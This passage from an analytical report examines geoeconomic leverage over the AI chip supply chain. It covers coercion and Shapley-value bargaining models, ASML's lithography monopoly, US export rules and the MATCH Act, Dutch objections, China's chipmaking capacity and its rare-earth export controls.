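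The hegemon makes each target a take-it-or-leave-it offer. It can demand payments, higher prices, limits on trade with a rival or political concessions, and the target accepts as long as it does at least as well as it would by refusing, a limit called the participation constraint. The economists proved that a hegemon never does worse by combining all its threats. They also found that the hegemon adds value to the world economy by enforcing agreements nobody else could, but destroys some by distorting trade in its own favour.

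Joint threats matter less within the chip supply chain than across separate activities, as when one state can threaten both a country's chip supply and its banks' access to dollars. A chipmaker that has lost its only source of lithography machines has already stopped production, so losing its design software too makes little difference.

In the model, a hegemon may be lenient with allies whose activities benefit it, such as countries that spend on a common defence. But a political ally can have an industry that the hegemon wants to restrain. A shorter article by the same economists, also called *A framework for geoeconomics*, suggests that the United States might regard Dutch semiconductor technology as unfriendly if it indirectly helped China produce technology that worried Washington.

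Cutting off supply usually hurts the hegemon too, so a target may not believe the threat. *Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2025) argues that because a hegemon deals with many targets over many years, it can still benefit from carrying out such a threat against one of them if the others then take later threats seriously.

### Why power rises steeply near monopoly

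How much a cut-off hurts buyers depends on the share of supply lost and how easily they can switch. Economists measure the ease of switching with the elasticity of substitution, s. If one supplier's price rises by 1% relative to another's, buyers reduce their purchases from it by about s% relative to their purchases from the other. A high s means the two products are close substitutes.

In the standard constant-elasticity model, the cost of one unit of an input that comes from several suppliers is

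P = (Σᵢ aᵢpᵢ^(1−s))^(1/(1−s)),

where pᵢ is supplier i's price and aᵢ reflects how useful its version is. Each supplier's share of spending equals its term in the sum divided by the whole sum. Removing suppliers with a combined share w therefore leaves 1 − w of the sum, and the cost is multiplied by

(1 − w)^(−1/(s−1)).

With s = 2, losing half the supply doubles the cost and losing 90% multiplies it by ten. *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) uses the same expression for the rise in the cost of a country's foreign inputs. It sets s at 6 for goods and 1.78 for financial services, the values used in the outer columns below.

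| Share of supply lost | Cost multiplied by, goods (s = 6) | s = 2 | Finance (s = 1.78) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.1 | 2 | 2.4 |
| 80% | 1.4 | 5 | 7.9 |
| 90% | 1.6 | 10 | 19 |
| 99% | 2.5 | 100 | about 370 |

These figures are very sensitive to s, which is hard to estimate. Lowering s from 2 to 1.78 nearly doubles the damage from losing 90% of supply. But the steep rise near monopoly does not depend on the exact value of s.

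Clayton and colleagues use it to question the common view in Washington that American financial power could easily survive a small Chinese alternative. If the United States and its allies went from controlling 90% of a country's foreign financial services to 80%, the cost multiplier in the table would fall from 19 to 7.9. A small or medium-sized country could use a supplier with 10% of the market to resist American pressure without becoming dependent on that supplier, so China would not gain the power that the United States and its allies lost. Countries can therefore make themselves much more secure by diversifying a few inputs, although Clayton and colleagues warn that uncoordinated attempts to do so would break up world trade more than anyone wants.

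As s falls towards 1, the damage from losing any supplier grows without limit. At 1 or below, every input is necessary, so losing any one of them stops production. In the chip industry, two makers of high-bandwidth memory can partly replace each other, so s is above 1 between them. Memory can't replace lithography, so s is close to zero between those two stages.

The formula also assumes that the remaining suppliers can sell as much as buyers want at the old price. This is reasonable for a small country that has lost one source of an ordinary good, but it describes AI memory in 2026 poorly because the factories needed to increase supply do not exist yet.

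### American and Chinese power in numbers

To estimate each hegemon's power over a country, Clayton and colleagues combined this formula with data on how much the country spends on each kind of input and how much it buys at home. They measured power as the profit that the country's producers would lose in a cut-off after switching to the best substitutes they could find. The table gives the losses for 2019 in log points, which are close to percentages when small. The American coalition includes the euro area, Britain, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. China's coalition consists of China, Russia, Belarus, Syria and Iran.

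| Target | US alone | American coalition | China alone | Chinese coalition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico | 13.8 | 25.7 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| Singapore | 6.2 | 34.0 | 7.8 | 8.2 |
| Vietnam | 1.4 | 12.0 | 6.8 | 7.0 |
| Taiwan | 3.5 | Member | 4.6 | 5.0 |
| South Korea | 2.4 | Member | 3.1 | 3.6 |
| Japan | 2.0 | Member | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| China | 0.6 | 4.2 | n/a | n/a |
| United States | n/a | n/a | 1.0 | 1.1 |

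American power relies heavily on finance, and Chinese power on manufactured goods. For example, finance accounts for more than 25% of American power over Mexico but less than 1% of Chinese power over Vietnam.

On these figures, China could hurt the United States slightly more than the United States, acting alone, could hurt China. If every ally joined the cut-off, the United States and its allies could do almost seven times as much damage to China as the United States could alone, but the allies' participation would have to be negotiated. Taiwan and South Korea, whose factories matter most for AI chips, were also more exposed to China than to the United States.

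The absolute losses are modest. Profits make up only about a fifth of income under the model's assumptions, so the American coalition's 4.2 points against China would come to less than 1% of Chinese national income. But the estimates cannot measure power over AI, because they put all goods and non-financial services into one category, which hides the inputs that matter most here. The economists point out that China may control very high shares of rare earths and other minerals that chipmakers need. The published tables also leave out members of the euro area, so they give no figure for the Netherlands.

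### Sharing a surplus between several suppliers

A model in which one state makes take-it-or-leave-it offers suits a hub, but it is less useful for co-production, where several states could each make such an offer. Economists often use the Shapley value for such cases, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in the early 1950s.

Imagine that the parties to a project arrive one at a time in random order. Each receives whatever its arrival adds to what those already present can produce. A party's Shapley value is its average receipt over all possible orders:

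φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)].

Here n is the number of parties, S is any group that doesn't include party i, |S| is its size, and v(S) is what S can produce by itself. The fraction is the probability that exactly the members of S arrive before i.

Suppose that making AI chips creates a surplus of 100, and that an incomplete set of suppliers creates nothing.

Suppose production needs a hub and any one of three interchangeable suppliers. If the four join in random order, the hub completes the set unless it joins first. It therefore completes the set three-quarters of the time, which gives it a value of 75 out of 100. The suppliers share the other 25 equally, about 8.3 each.

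**Three necessary suppliers.** Only the last to arrive adds anything, and each is last a third of the time. Each gets 33.3.

A and B are the sole suppliers of two necessary stages, and C and D compete to supply the third. A completes the set if it comes last, which has a probability of 1/4, or if it comes third after B and one of the competing pair, which has a probability of 1/4 × 2/3 = 1/6. These add up to 5/12, so A and B get 41.7 each. C completes the set only if it comes third, after A and B, which has a probability of 1/12, so C and D get 8.3 each.

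| Structure | Division of 100 |
|---|---|
| Hub and three interchangeable suppliers | 75; 8.3; 8.3; 8.3 |
| Three necessary suppliers | 33.3; 33.3; 33.3 |
| Three stages, one with two suppliers | 41.7; 41.7; 8.3; 8.3 |

A competitor therefore reduces the share of the duplicated stage's original supplier by three quarters, from 33.3 to 8.3. The newcomer gets only a third of that loss, and the other two thirds go to the states that still have monopolies. Those states have good reason to protect their own monopolies and to encourage competitors to other states' monopolies.

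Another way to divide the surplus is the core, the set of divisions that no group could improve on by leaving to make its own deal. *Links Are Not Enough* (2026), which models countries bargaining over international agreements, compares the core, which gives everything to the indispensable countries, with the Shapley value, which spreads the gains according to contribution. In the example with a hub, the core gives the hub all 100, because it can replace any supplier that asks for a share. With three necessary suppliers, any division of the 100 is stable, including one that gives a single state 98.

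The best evidence for using the Shapley value in a real supply chain comes from natural gas. Hubert and Ikonnikova (2009), in *Investment Options and Bargaining Power the Eurasian Supply Chain for Natural Gas*, applied it to the pipelines that carried Russian gas to Europe through Belarus and Ukraine. The two transit countries were strong when the analysis covered only who could block existing pipelines. Russia dominated once the analysis included pipelines it could build, mainly because one under the Baltic Sea could reach its customers directly. The calculated shares matched the terms of actual transit agreements surprisingly well, and better than shares calculated with the nucleolus, a rival method that makes the least satisfied group as satisfied as possible.

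*Modelling transfer profits as externalities in a cooperative game-theoretic model* (2019) cites a later study of three major pipeline projects with a similar result. The Shapley value could explain which projects succeeded, while the nucleolus predicted investments that didn't match what companies did. All this evidence comes from one industry, and a pipeline is much easier to copy than a chip factory. But it suggests that a state's outside option includes what it could build as well as what it already has.

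### The examples in the AI supply chain

The hub example resembles TSMC's position in advanced packaging, with SK hynix, Samsung and Micron as the memory suppliers. If any of the three could supply the whole market, TSMC would get 75 out of 100 and each memory maker 8.3. None of them could do that soon, so each memory maker has more bargaining power than its 8.3 share implies.

South Korea could control the exports of both SK hynix and Samsung, but this would increase its bargaining power only if Micron were too small to fill the gap. If Micron could fill it, Taiwan would face two suppliers, South Korea and the United States, and the shares would be 66.7 for Taiwan and 16.7 for each supplier. South Korea's two companies had the same combined share when they bargained separately.

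The example of three necessary suppliers roughly fits the Netherlands (EUV lithography), Taiwan (advanced fabrication) and South Korea (high-bandwidth memory). Adding the United States, for its design software and chipmaking tools, reduces each share to 25, and adding China, for its gallium, reduces it to 20. The calculation ignores the price of each input, so China's share for a trace amount of gallium equals Taiwan's share for fabrication in the world's most expensive factories.

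The four-state example without China can account for capacity if we assume that the surplus is proportional to the number of chips. Micron has about 18% of the memory market, so the other three states could produce 18% of the full surplus without South Korea. South Korea's share then falls from 25% to 20.5%, and each of the other states' shares rises to 26.5%. If American factories could make all the memory, South Korea's share would be zero, lower than the 8.3% in the earlier example, where the new supplier offered only memory. South Korea could never complete a set without the United States, which also controls a stage that South Korea cannot bypass.

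Extraterritorial controls can give a government a second way to stop production. The United States, for example, has two if it can veto the sale of Dutch machines as well as American software. Its Shapley value is no higher with two vetoes than with one, because one is enough to stop production. The second veto becomes valuable when someone finds a way around the first.

### Time, security and the interests of companies

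Many suppliers can't be replaced within a year but can be within ten. The Shapley examples leave this out because they treat a substitute as something that either exists or doesn't. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) cites OECD figures that chip production can involve more than a thousand steps and, for some chips, as many as 500 specialised chemicals. Japanese firms are important suppliers of photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that lets a lithography machine print its pattern. Replacing design software is also slow, because engineers have to test the tools, the component libraries and the factory's specifications together.

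Far more states can therefore disrupt production for a few months than can block it for a decade. If ten states each held a necessary input, each would get 10. Clayton and colleagues' estimates are for the medium run, and they note that their model does not yet account for the time it takes to build new capacity.

Military dependence is harder to add, and *A Framework for Geoeconomics* mostly leaves military power out. South Korea and the Netherlands have defence treaties with the United States, and Taiwan relies on American weapons and the hope of American help. A simple example shows how much this dependence could matter. If two states each hold a necessary input and would lose only the surplus by failing to agree, they split 100 equally. If failing to agree would also damage one state's security by an amount worth 40, the Shapley value gives that state 30 and its partner 70, although neither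 state's ability to make chips has changed.

The United States has used such pressure on a close ally before. During the 1956 Suez crisis, it threatened to withhold support for the pound while Britain was running short of foreign currency, and Britain withdrew its troops from the canal. The Dutch and Taiwanese governments may likewise have less freedom to use their countries' monopolies than one would expect from the figures for the chip supply chain.

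Governments also have to act through companies, whose interests may differ from their own. *The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) opens with the example of lithography, where the United States could try to stop sales to China by pressing ASML directly or by pressing the Dutch government to restrict ASML's exports. The paper then examines when a hegemon does better by pressing the company and when it does better by pressing the government.

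Suppose, for example, that a country's carmakers earn 60 from American inputs. Its phone companies earn 20 from American inputs and 50 from Chinese equipment, which the United States wants them to drop. Threatening to cut off the phone companies' American inputs won't be enough, since they would rather lose 20 than 50. Threatening the government with a cutoff for both industries may work, because it would lose 80 by refusing, more than the 50 it would lose by complying.

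But the Chinese equipment may be worth 50 only while most companies use it, and 15 once the others have dropped it. The United States can then approach the phone companies one by one, and a company that expects the others to comply will give up 15 to keep 20. The government would count the full 50, so it would demand more in return for agreeing. A state may therefore formally control a necessary input while its companies, each acting sensibly, give away much of the bargaining power that comes with it.

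### When several monopolists ask too much

All the Shapley examples assume that the parties reach a deal and disagree only about the shares, which is optimistic when there are several necessary suppliers. Akimitsu cites a 1950 result by the economist Joseph Spengler that a chain of monopolies, each selling to the next, produces less and charges more than a single company that owns the whole chain.

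A related problem arises when monopolists sell separate parts of one product. Suppose buyers want 100 AI chips if chips are free, and one fewer for every dollar of total fees per chip. A state that controlled every stage would do best by charging $50 per chip, selling 50 chips and earning $2,500. If three states each control a stage and set their fees separately, each will charge $25. The total fee is then $75, buyers take only 25 chips, and the states together earn $1,875. Each would gain if all three charged less, but none gains by lowering its fee alone, because most of the benefit goes to the other two.

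Non-financial conditions can add up in the same way. One state might require inspections of data centres, another might restrict who can rent the chips, and a third might ask for support in an unrelated trade dispute. A buyer could find each demand tolerable but the combination worse than building its own supply. States could avoid this by agreeing on a single set of conditions, which is part of the appeal of proposals for middle powers to pool their leverage. A state that controls a hub can set conditions alone, though nothing obliges it to choose ones that make AI safer.

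## Chip lithography: a monopoly that no single state controls

The Dutch company ASML has a monopoly on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, but the Dutch and American governments can each block a sale to China. ASML gets its mirrors and lasers from Germany and its light sources from California. Since 2019, the United States has used its control over technology and parts, along with diplomatic pressure, to influence where the machines go.

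### How a scanner prints a chip

A lithography machine, or scanner, shines light onto a mask, a plate that carries the pattern for one layer of a chip. Lenses or mirrors shrink the image to a quarter of its size and project it onto a wafer with a light-sensitive coating. The light changes the coating's chemistry, so a developing liquid washes part of it away and leaves a pattern that other machines etch into the wafer. An advanced chip has dozens of layers, and each must line up with the one below to within a few nanometres (billionths of a metre). Engineers call the alignment error overlay.

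The wavelength of the light limits how fine the pattern can be:

half-pitch = k₁ × λ / NA

The half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next, and λ is the wavelength. NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the optics can gather. The factor k₁ depends on the manufacturing process and cannot fall below 0.25 in a single exposure.

The best deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines are immersion scanners, which hold a film of water between the last lens and the wafer. The water improves resolution by raising the numerical aperture from about 0.93 to 1.35. EUV machines improve resolution much more by using a shorter wavelength.

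| | Immersion DUV | EUV |
|---|---|---|
| Wavelength | 193 nm | 13.5 nm |
| Numerical aperture | 1.35 | 0.33 (0.55 in the newest model) |
| Finest half-pitch in one exposure | About 36 nm | About 10 nm (6 nm) |
| Optics | Mostly lenses, with water above the wafer | Mirrors in a vacuum |
| Makers | ASML, Nikon | ASML |

A factory can print finer patterns with an immersion scanner by splitting a dense pattern across several exposures. TSMC made its first "7-nanometre" chips this way, and China's SMIC still makes its best chips this way. (The name refers to a generation of technology and no longer measures any part of the chip.) Each extra exposure takes machine time and adds overlay error, which ruins more chips. If a layer needs four DUV exposures instead of one EUV exposure, a factory with a fixed number of scanners can print only a quarter as many of those layers. China's output of advanced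 chips therefore depends heavily on how many immersion scanners it has and how well they run.

### Why only ASML makes EUV machines

Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the machine has to work in a vacuum and use mirrors. Even the best mirrors, made of alternating layers of molybdenum and silicon, reflect only about 70% of the light. After ten reflections, less than 3% is left, so the source has to be extremely bright. In ASML's design, a generator releases about 50,000 droplets of molten tin every second. A laser hits each droplet twice, first to flatten it and then to turn it into a plasma that gives off EUV light.

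Much of the early research was American. In 1997 a group of chipmakers led by Intel began paying US national laboratories to develop EUV. The US government let ASML join but kept out Nikon and Canon, the Japanese companies that led the lithography market, because it feared Japanese competition. In return, ASML agreed to do some of its research and buy some of its parts in the United States. It bought the last large American lithography company in 2001 and Cymer, a maker of light sources in San Diego, in 2013. Intel, TSMC and Samsung invested in ASML in 2012 to speed up the work, but chipmakers did not use EUV for mass production until about 2019. By then Nikon and Canon had given up on it. Any new competitor would need decades of experience and suppliers as good as ASML's, and would then have to win over the same few customers.

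The German companies Zeiss and Trumpf make the mirrors and the laser that hits the tin, respectively. Germany therefore also supplies necessary parts, but it would find it hard to restrict their supply on its own, because EU rules let most such goods move freely between member states. The United States faces no such limit on parts made in San Diego.

Scanners also need constant maintenance after delivery. ASML and the Japanese toolmaker Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff at customers' factories to calibrate machines and replace parts, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, an analysis based partly on interviews with officials and people in the industry. This gives suppliers, and the governments that regulate them, some power over machines sold years ago.

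### How American law reaches a Dutch machine

US export rules apply to many goods made abroad. Under the de minimis rule, a foreign-made product can need an American licence if controlled American parts make up more than a set share of its value, usually 25% for sales to China.

The foreign direct product rule can cover foreign-made goods that contain no American parts. It applies to goods that are the direct product of certain American technology or software, and to goods from a plant whose major equipment is itself such a product. The Commerce Department used this rule against Huawei in 2020. TSMC, which was making Huawei's chips in Taiwan, had to stop because it used American tools.

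Washington can widen both rules. The *MATCH Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill on chipmaking tools, would lower the permitted share of controlled American content to zero. It would also cover any foreign product containing a chip that American technology presumably helped to design or make. Nearly every modern machine contains such a chip, so this provision could reach almost any chipmaking tool in the world.

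ASML could in theory ignore an American order, but the United States could fine it or cut it off from American technology, including the Cymer light sources it needs to build EUV machines. A cut-off would also hurt the United States, since Intel and TSMC's Arizona plants depend on ASML. The threat works partly because ASML would lose far more from a cut-off than from giving up its Chinese customers.

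### From one withheld licence to a joint policy

In 2018 the Dutch government licensed ASML to ship an EUV machine to a Chinese customer, reportedly SMIC. The Trump administration wanted to stop the sale, but American officials reportedly found that the machine contained too few American parts for them to block it under the 25% rule. They lobbied the Dutch government instead. The licence expired in mid-2019 and the Dutch did not renew it. ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China, as Stanciuc notes in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (2026).

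In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making advanced chips. It also barred Americans from supporting advanced Chinese chip factories without a licence, so American toolmakers withdrew their staff. ASML told its American employees to stop serving customers in China, but its other employees could continue. The rules put American toolmakers at a disadvantage and left China with other suppliers, so the United States needed the Netherlands and Japan to adopt similar restrictions.

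The three governments reached an understanding in January 2023 but never published it. Japan began requiring export licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment in July, and the Netherlands did the same for its more advanced immersion scanners in September. Neither country's rules named China, although both sets were clearly aimed at it. The Dutch government said it wanted to keep its technology out of foreign weapons, avoid long-term strategic dependence and preserve its technological lead. Both countries also rely on the United States for defence and knew it might extend its own rules if they refused.

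The agreement still allowed ASML to sell China some older immersion scanners, which can make advanced chips through repeated exposures. It also allowed Dutch and Japanese companies to keep servicing machines in advanced Chinese factories. Chinese chipmakers had several months to stock up after news of the planned controls came out.

The United States soon used its own law to close part of the gap. In October 2023 it removed the 25% threshold for two of the older immersion models when sold to advanced Chinese factories, so ASML needed an American licence for those sales. In September 2024 the Netherlands introduced its own licence requirement for the same models, and ASML could again apply to the Dutch government. The Netherlands regained formal control over the sales by adopting roughly the restriction the United States wanted.

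In December 2024 the United States extended the foreign direct product rule to more chipmaking tools but exempted the Netherlands and Japan. ChinaTalk finds no substantive tightening of the chip and equipment controls after that. The second Trump administration was more interested in loosening them, and Congress took over the push for tougher rules.

### The MATCH Act

Members of Congress from both parties introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act in April 2026. The bill would require American officials to negotiate matching controls with allied countries that make chipmaking equipment. If a country did not agree by a deadline, the officials would have to impose American controls on its products. They could lift those controls if the country later adopted equivalent rules.

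The first version of the bill alarmed the industry, and its sponsor soon offered a substitute, the *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the amended bill 36 to 8, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50.

| | House bill as introduced | House substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for allies | 150 days | 240 days |
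| Possible extension | 90 days | 60 days |
| Licences to supply listed Chinese factories | Refused | Normally refused |
| Licences to service machines there | Refused | Required, with no rule that officials refuse them |
| Expiry of the law | After five years | After five years |

The substitute kept a ban on immersion scanners for all of China but dropped many other restrictions, Freifeld reported for Reuters. The Senate sponsors' version keeps the 150-day deadline, according to Stanciuc.

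In the original bill, servicing includes remote troubleshooting, software updates, training and sharing good maintenance practice. The bill exempts existing factories in China owned by companies from friendly countries. This would protect the memory plants that Samsung and SK hynix run there and so avoid a dispute with South Korea.

Supporters say the bill would treat toolmakers equally, because American companies cannot service advanced Chinese factories but ASML and Tokyo Electron can. The complaint about servicing is fair, but American companies still do substantial business in China. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA together earned $19 billion there in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion*.

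The Commerce Department can currently relax the controls without asking Congress. The bill would also stop a president from trading them away. Both House texts expire after five years, so ChinaTalk overstates the result when it calls it "almost immutable". Reiners (2026), in *New US Chip Controls Squeeze Europe*, adds that the White House could decide how strictly to apply the law.

The White House opposed the bill in August, according to Semafor. Reiners says it looked unlikely to pass until November, when a scandal over smuggled Nvidia chips strengthened supporters of tougher controls. Lawmakers have tied the measure to the annual defence bill. On 3 December Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for a group of chip bills that committee members wanted in the defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*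 (2026).

The bill's passage was still uncertain on 8 December. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, said the proposal was too broad and might slip into 2027 if Congress could not amend it in time, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). Democrats will control both houses by then, but a delay would not necessarily kill the bill, because it has sponsors from both parties and Gallego expects enough support for further restrictions.

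### The Dutch response

Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, the Dutch trade minister, told parliament on 26 November that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to", as Quell reported in *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (2026). He said the US bill could leave ASML unable to do any business in China. He also accused Washington of a double standard for still allowing sales of some advanced AI chips to China while asking allies to tighten their controls. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times reported this accusation approvingly in Ma's *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (2026), but it is a fair one. It is hard to persuade an ally to stop selling China chipmaking machines while selling China better chips than it could make with them.

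Sjoerdsma has been working with the European Commission, Germany and France to stop the bill. If it passes, he plans to ask Washington not to enforce it. He also plans to work with the EU to limit its effects, possibly with countermeasures, which he has not publicly specified. The most powerful countermeasure would be to withhold ASML's machines from American factories, but the United States could respond by withholding light sources, and the Netherlands would be antagonising the country it relies on for defence.

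Dutch trade minister Sjoerdsma planned to spend two days in Washington from 9 December lobbying against the Match Act. The Dutch had already tried to reassure Congress in June by joining Pax Silica, an American-led group that coordinates chip and AI supply chains (Darroch, *Trade minister Sjoerdsma to fly to US to lobby against Match Act*, 2026).

ASML expects about 20% of its 2026 sales to come from China. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion in sales is at risk. Losing that much would be serious but probably not crippling, as demand for AI chips brought ASML record sales of €11.7 billion in the third quarter. The investment bank JP Morgan cut its forecast for ASML's 2028 revenue by 10% in anticipation of the bill. The Dutch government's complaints are mostly about who sets its export policy. Sjoerdsma said the Netherlands "decides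 its own export control policy", although American pressure has done much to shape that policy since 2019.

European allies have refused to follow American export controls before. In 1982 the Reagan administration ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline to Western Europe. European governments told their companies to carry on, and Reagan dropped the sanctions a few months later. ChinaTalk thinks the Dutch case is different, because the United States and the Netherlands have been negotiating for years and the sales to China matter to particular companies but not to Dutch security. The Dutch and Japanese have also tacitly accepted American use of the foreign direct product rule to stop banned tools from being smuggled through other countries.

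ASML needs American technology for every EUV machine, so it might not dare to obey a Dutch order to keep selling, much as European companies did not dare to trade with Iran through INSTEX.

### What China can make and what it still needs

China has no EUV machines from ASML, but it can make advanced chips. By 2023, SMIC was using immersion scanners and repeated exposures to produce 7-nanometre chips for Huawei's phones. The number of advanced chips China makes now is much harder to establish. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of US export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, when Nvidia was selling millions. That estimate is old, and Kessler's department had an interest in showing that its controls worked.

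Broader figures, such as the value of China's chip exports, can mislead. That value rose 103.9% in the first eight months of 2026, according to customs data in Zhang's *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (2026). But the average value per chip rose 95.8%, so the number of chips grew by only about 4%. The data also cover every kind of chip, and a worldwide memory shortage has pushed up prices.

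China's stock of immersion scanners is better documented. *Washington's Overlooked Leverage Over China's Chip Ambitions* (Chiu, 2026) gives a figure of 343 machines for advanced chipmaking. In *Lithography War* (2026), @lithos_graphein, a pseudonymous writer who reports 30 years in the industry, estimates that there are about 350, worth more than $25 billion.

Chinese companies are also building their own lithography machines. Chiu expected leading Chinese chipmakers to receive a Chinese-made immersion scanner by the end of 2026, but judged that the new machines were not yet ready for production. EUV machines are further off. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype that generated EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The government was aiming for working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

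For now, China's advanced factories rely on ASML's machines and on the people who maintain them. FDD Action (2026), an American lobbying group that supports the MATCH Act, says ending service could make Huawei's existing machines obsolete within a few years. Some experts told ChinaTalk that tools would stop working within a year.

ChinaTalk itself is more doubtful. Most of the engineers who service these machines in China are Chinese, and could work for the factories directly if ASML left. Parts would be a bigger problem, because a DUV scanner wears out its laser light source, which usually comes from Cymer or the Japanese company Gigaphoton. Beijing RSLaser, a Chinese company, might supply a replacement, and unauthorised sellers already offer copies of many parts. Nobody seems to know how long a factory could keep its scanners accurate enough for advanced chips this way.

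A cut-off would also affect buyers elsewhere. The Chinese memory makers CXMT and YMTC depend heavily on ASML, and CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* warns that disrupting them would raise memory prices further for American cloud and electronics companies.

### Buying time or building a competitor

The case that the controls bought time is strongest for EUV. Seven years after the Dutch let the licence lapse, China still has no EUV machine that can mass-produce chips, so its factories have to use slower and more wasteful methods. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said in the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026) that China could not make its own chips without foreign tools and probably would not be able to for years. He exaggerated China's weakness, but was probably right that replacing the tools will take years.

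ASML's executives argue that more restrictions would create a competitor. Roger Dassen, the finance chief, said in October that the MATCH Act would speed up China's development of rival technology, and chief executive Christophe Fouquet gave a similar warning in November. They have an obvious interest in keeping the sales, but their argument is plausible. A Chinese factory that can buy from ASML has little reason to risk production on an unproven local machine. If it loses that option, it becomes the local toolmaker's first serious customer and helps find and fix the machine's faults.

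@lithos_graphein takes this argument furthest, claiming that Nikon makes immersion scanners as good as ASML's but cannot get them into advanced factories. A Chinese newcomer would therefore have even less chance while ASML remained available. @lithos_graphein also argues that cutting off service would give a Chinese toolmaker hundreds of ASML machines to take apart, along with the operating data ASML uses to improve them, and predicts that China will not have competitive immersion scanners by 2030 unless the United States forces ASML to leave.

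Chiu draws the opposite conclusion about servicing, arguing that continued service from American and allied companies speeds up China's progress and that existing US rules allow a response. The disagreement is over whether Chinese toolmakers learn more from working alongside ASML's engineers or from having ASML's machines to themselves, which public evidence does not settle.

Chinese companies have been trying to build lithography machines for about two decades, since well before the controls, and have repeatedly failed. The controls gave the government a stronger reason to fund this work and gave chipmakers a reason to accept worse domestic machines. They have probably both delayed China's advanced chipmaking and made China more likely to eventually do without ASML. The EUV ban looks easier to justify than stopping DUV service, because China was so far behind on EUV that even a much greater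 effort would take many years, while it already has DUV machines and is closer to making its own.

The value of the delay depends on how governments use it. The United States and its allies have used lithography to slow China down, but have not offered China machines or service in return for accepting safety rules. Such an offer would need Dutch and American consent, and China would have to believe that neither government would later withdraw it. The MATCH Act would make this harder, because an American president could no longer promise to relax the main controls without going back to Congress.

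## Retaliation and substitution: how leverage wears out

A government facing a cut-off can give in, retaliate by withholding something the other side needs, or help its companies build a substitute for what they would lose.

A chipmaker that earns 100 a year with a foreign machine and would earn 70 without it will give up at most 30 a year to keep it. If a local toolmaker improves until the chipmaker could earn 90 with a local machine, that maximum falls to 10. Without a local substitute, retaliation leaves the maximum at 30 but makes the threat to withhold the machine expensive to carry out. If the chipmaker's government can stop mineral exports at a cost of 50 a year to the seller's country, the seller's government would do better not to try to extract the 30.

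An official can resume mineral exports by signing licences and stop them again later, so a truce leaves the power to retaliate mostly intact. A substitute machine takes years to develop but remains available after the dispute ends. Most of the lasting loss of leverage therefore comes from substitution. Retaliation speeds up substitution because everyone affected starts looking for other suppliers.

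### China's rare-earth controls

Rare earths are 17 metals whose most important use is in strong permanent magnets. Small amounts of two of them, dysprosium and terbium, keep these magnets working at high temperatures, for example in electric cars and missiles. Lithography machines also use rare-earth magnets in the motors that position the wafer.

On 4 April 2025, two days after President Trump announced steep new tariffs, China began requiring licences to export seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, and magnets containing them. The rule applied to every destination. Chinese customs recorded 46 tonnes of magnet exports to the United States in May, about 93% less than a year earlier. Ford closed a Chicago factory for a week, Suzuki paused production of a small car in Japan, and several European parts makers stopped production lines. The European Parliament's *China's rare-earth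 export restrictions* (2025) notes that the controls also hurt industry in the EU, which had not imposed the tariffs.

Meanwhile, American tariffs on Chinese goods had reached 145% and Chinese tariffs on American goods 125%. Both governments cut their tariffs in May, but the United States complained that China was still issuing licences too slowly and restricted sales of chip-design software to China. The two governments reached another deal in June. Magnet exports to the United States rose to 353 tonnes that month, and the United States lifted the software restrictions in July. It also agreed to let Nvidia resume selling the H20, a weaker AI chip made for the Chinese market, after stopping those sales in April. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the H20 was part of the magnet deal, but other officials gave different reasons for the decision.

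That August, Farrell and Newman returned to their theory in *The Weaponized World Economy*, an essay in Foreign Affairs. They argued that the United States now faced the methods it had long used on others, and that it had loosened its chip controls because its car industry needed rare earths. China had spent years building the laws and agencies to use its position, while the Trump administration was cutting the American staff who understood such tools. China thus met both conditions of their original theory, jurisdiction over a hub and institutions able to use it. Its licensing system also has a panopticon effect, since foreign companies have to tell Chinese officials what they make with the magnets and who buys it.

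The essay came out before the larger confrontation. On 29 September the US Commerce Department's Affiliates Rule extended the export blacklist to companies at least half owned by listed firms. On 9 October China announced controls on five more rare earths, on processing technology and equipment, and on some battery and industrial-diamond materials, along with a rule for goods made abroad. Tom's Hardware's *China suspends rare-earth export control measures* puts that rule's threshold at 0.1% of an item's value, compared with the 25% that usually applies to American parts in goods sold to China. Chinese officials said they would decide case by case on licences for making advanced chips and for AI research with possible military uses.

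This was the first time China had tried to control rare earths on the scale of American chip controls, and it could have affected almost every stage of the AI supply chain. It is hard to know how well it would have worked, because few manufacturers can trace a thousandth of a product's value back to a Chinese refinery, and the rule for foreign-made goods was not due to take effect until December.

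### What Washington gave up, and what China kept

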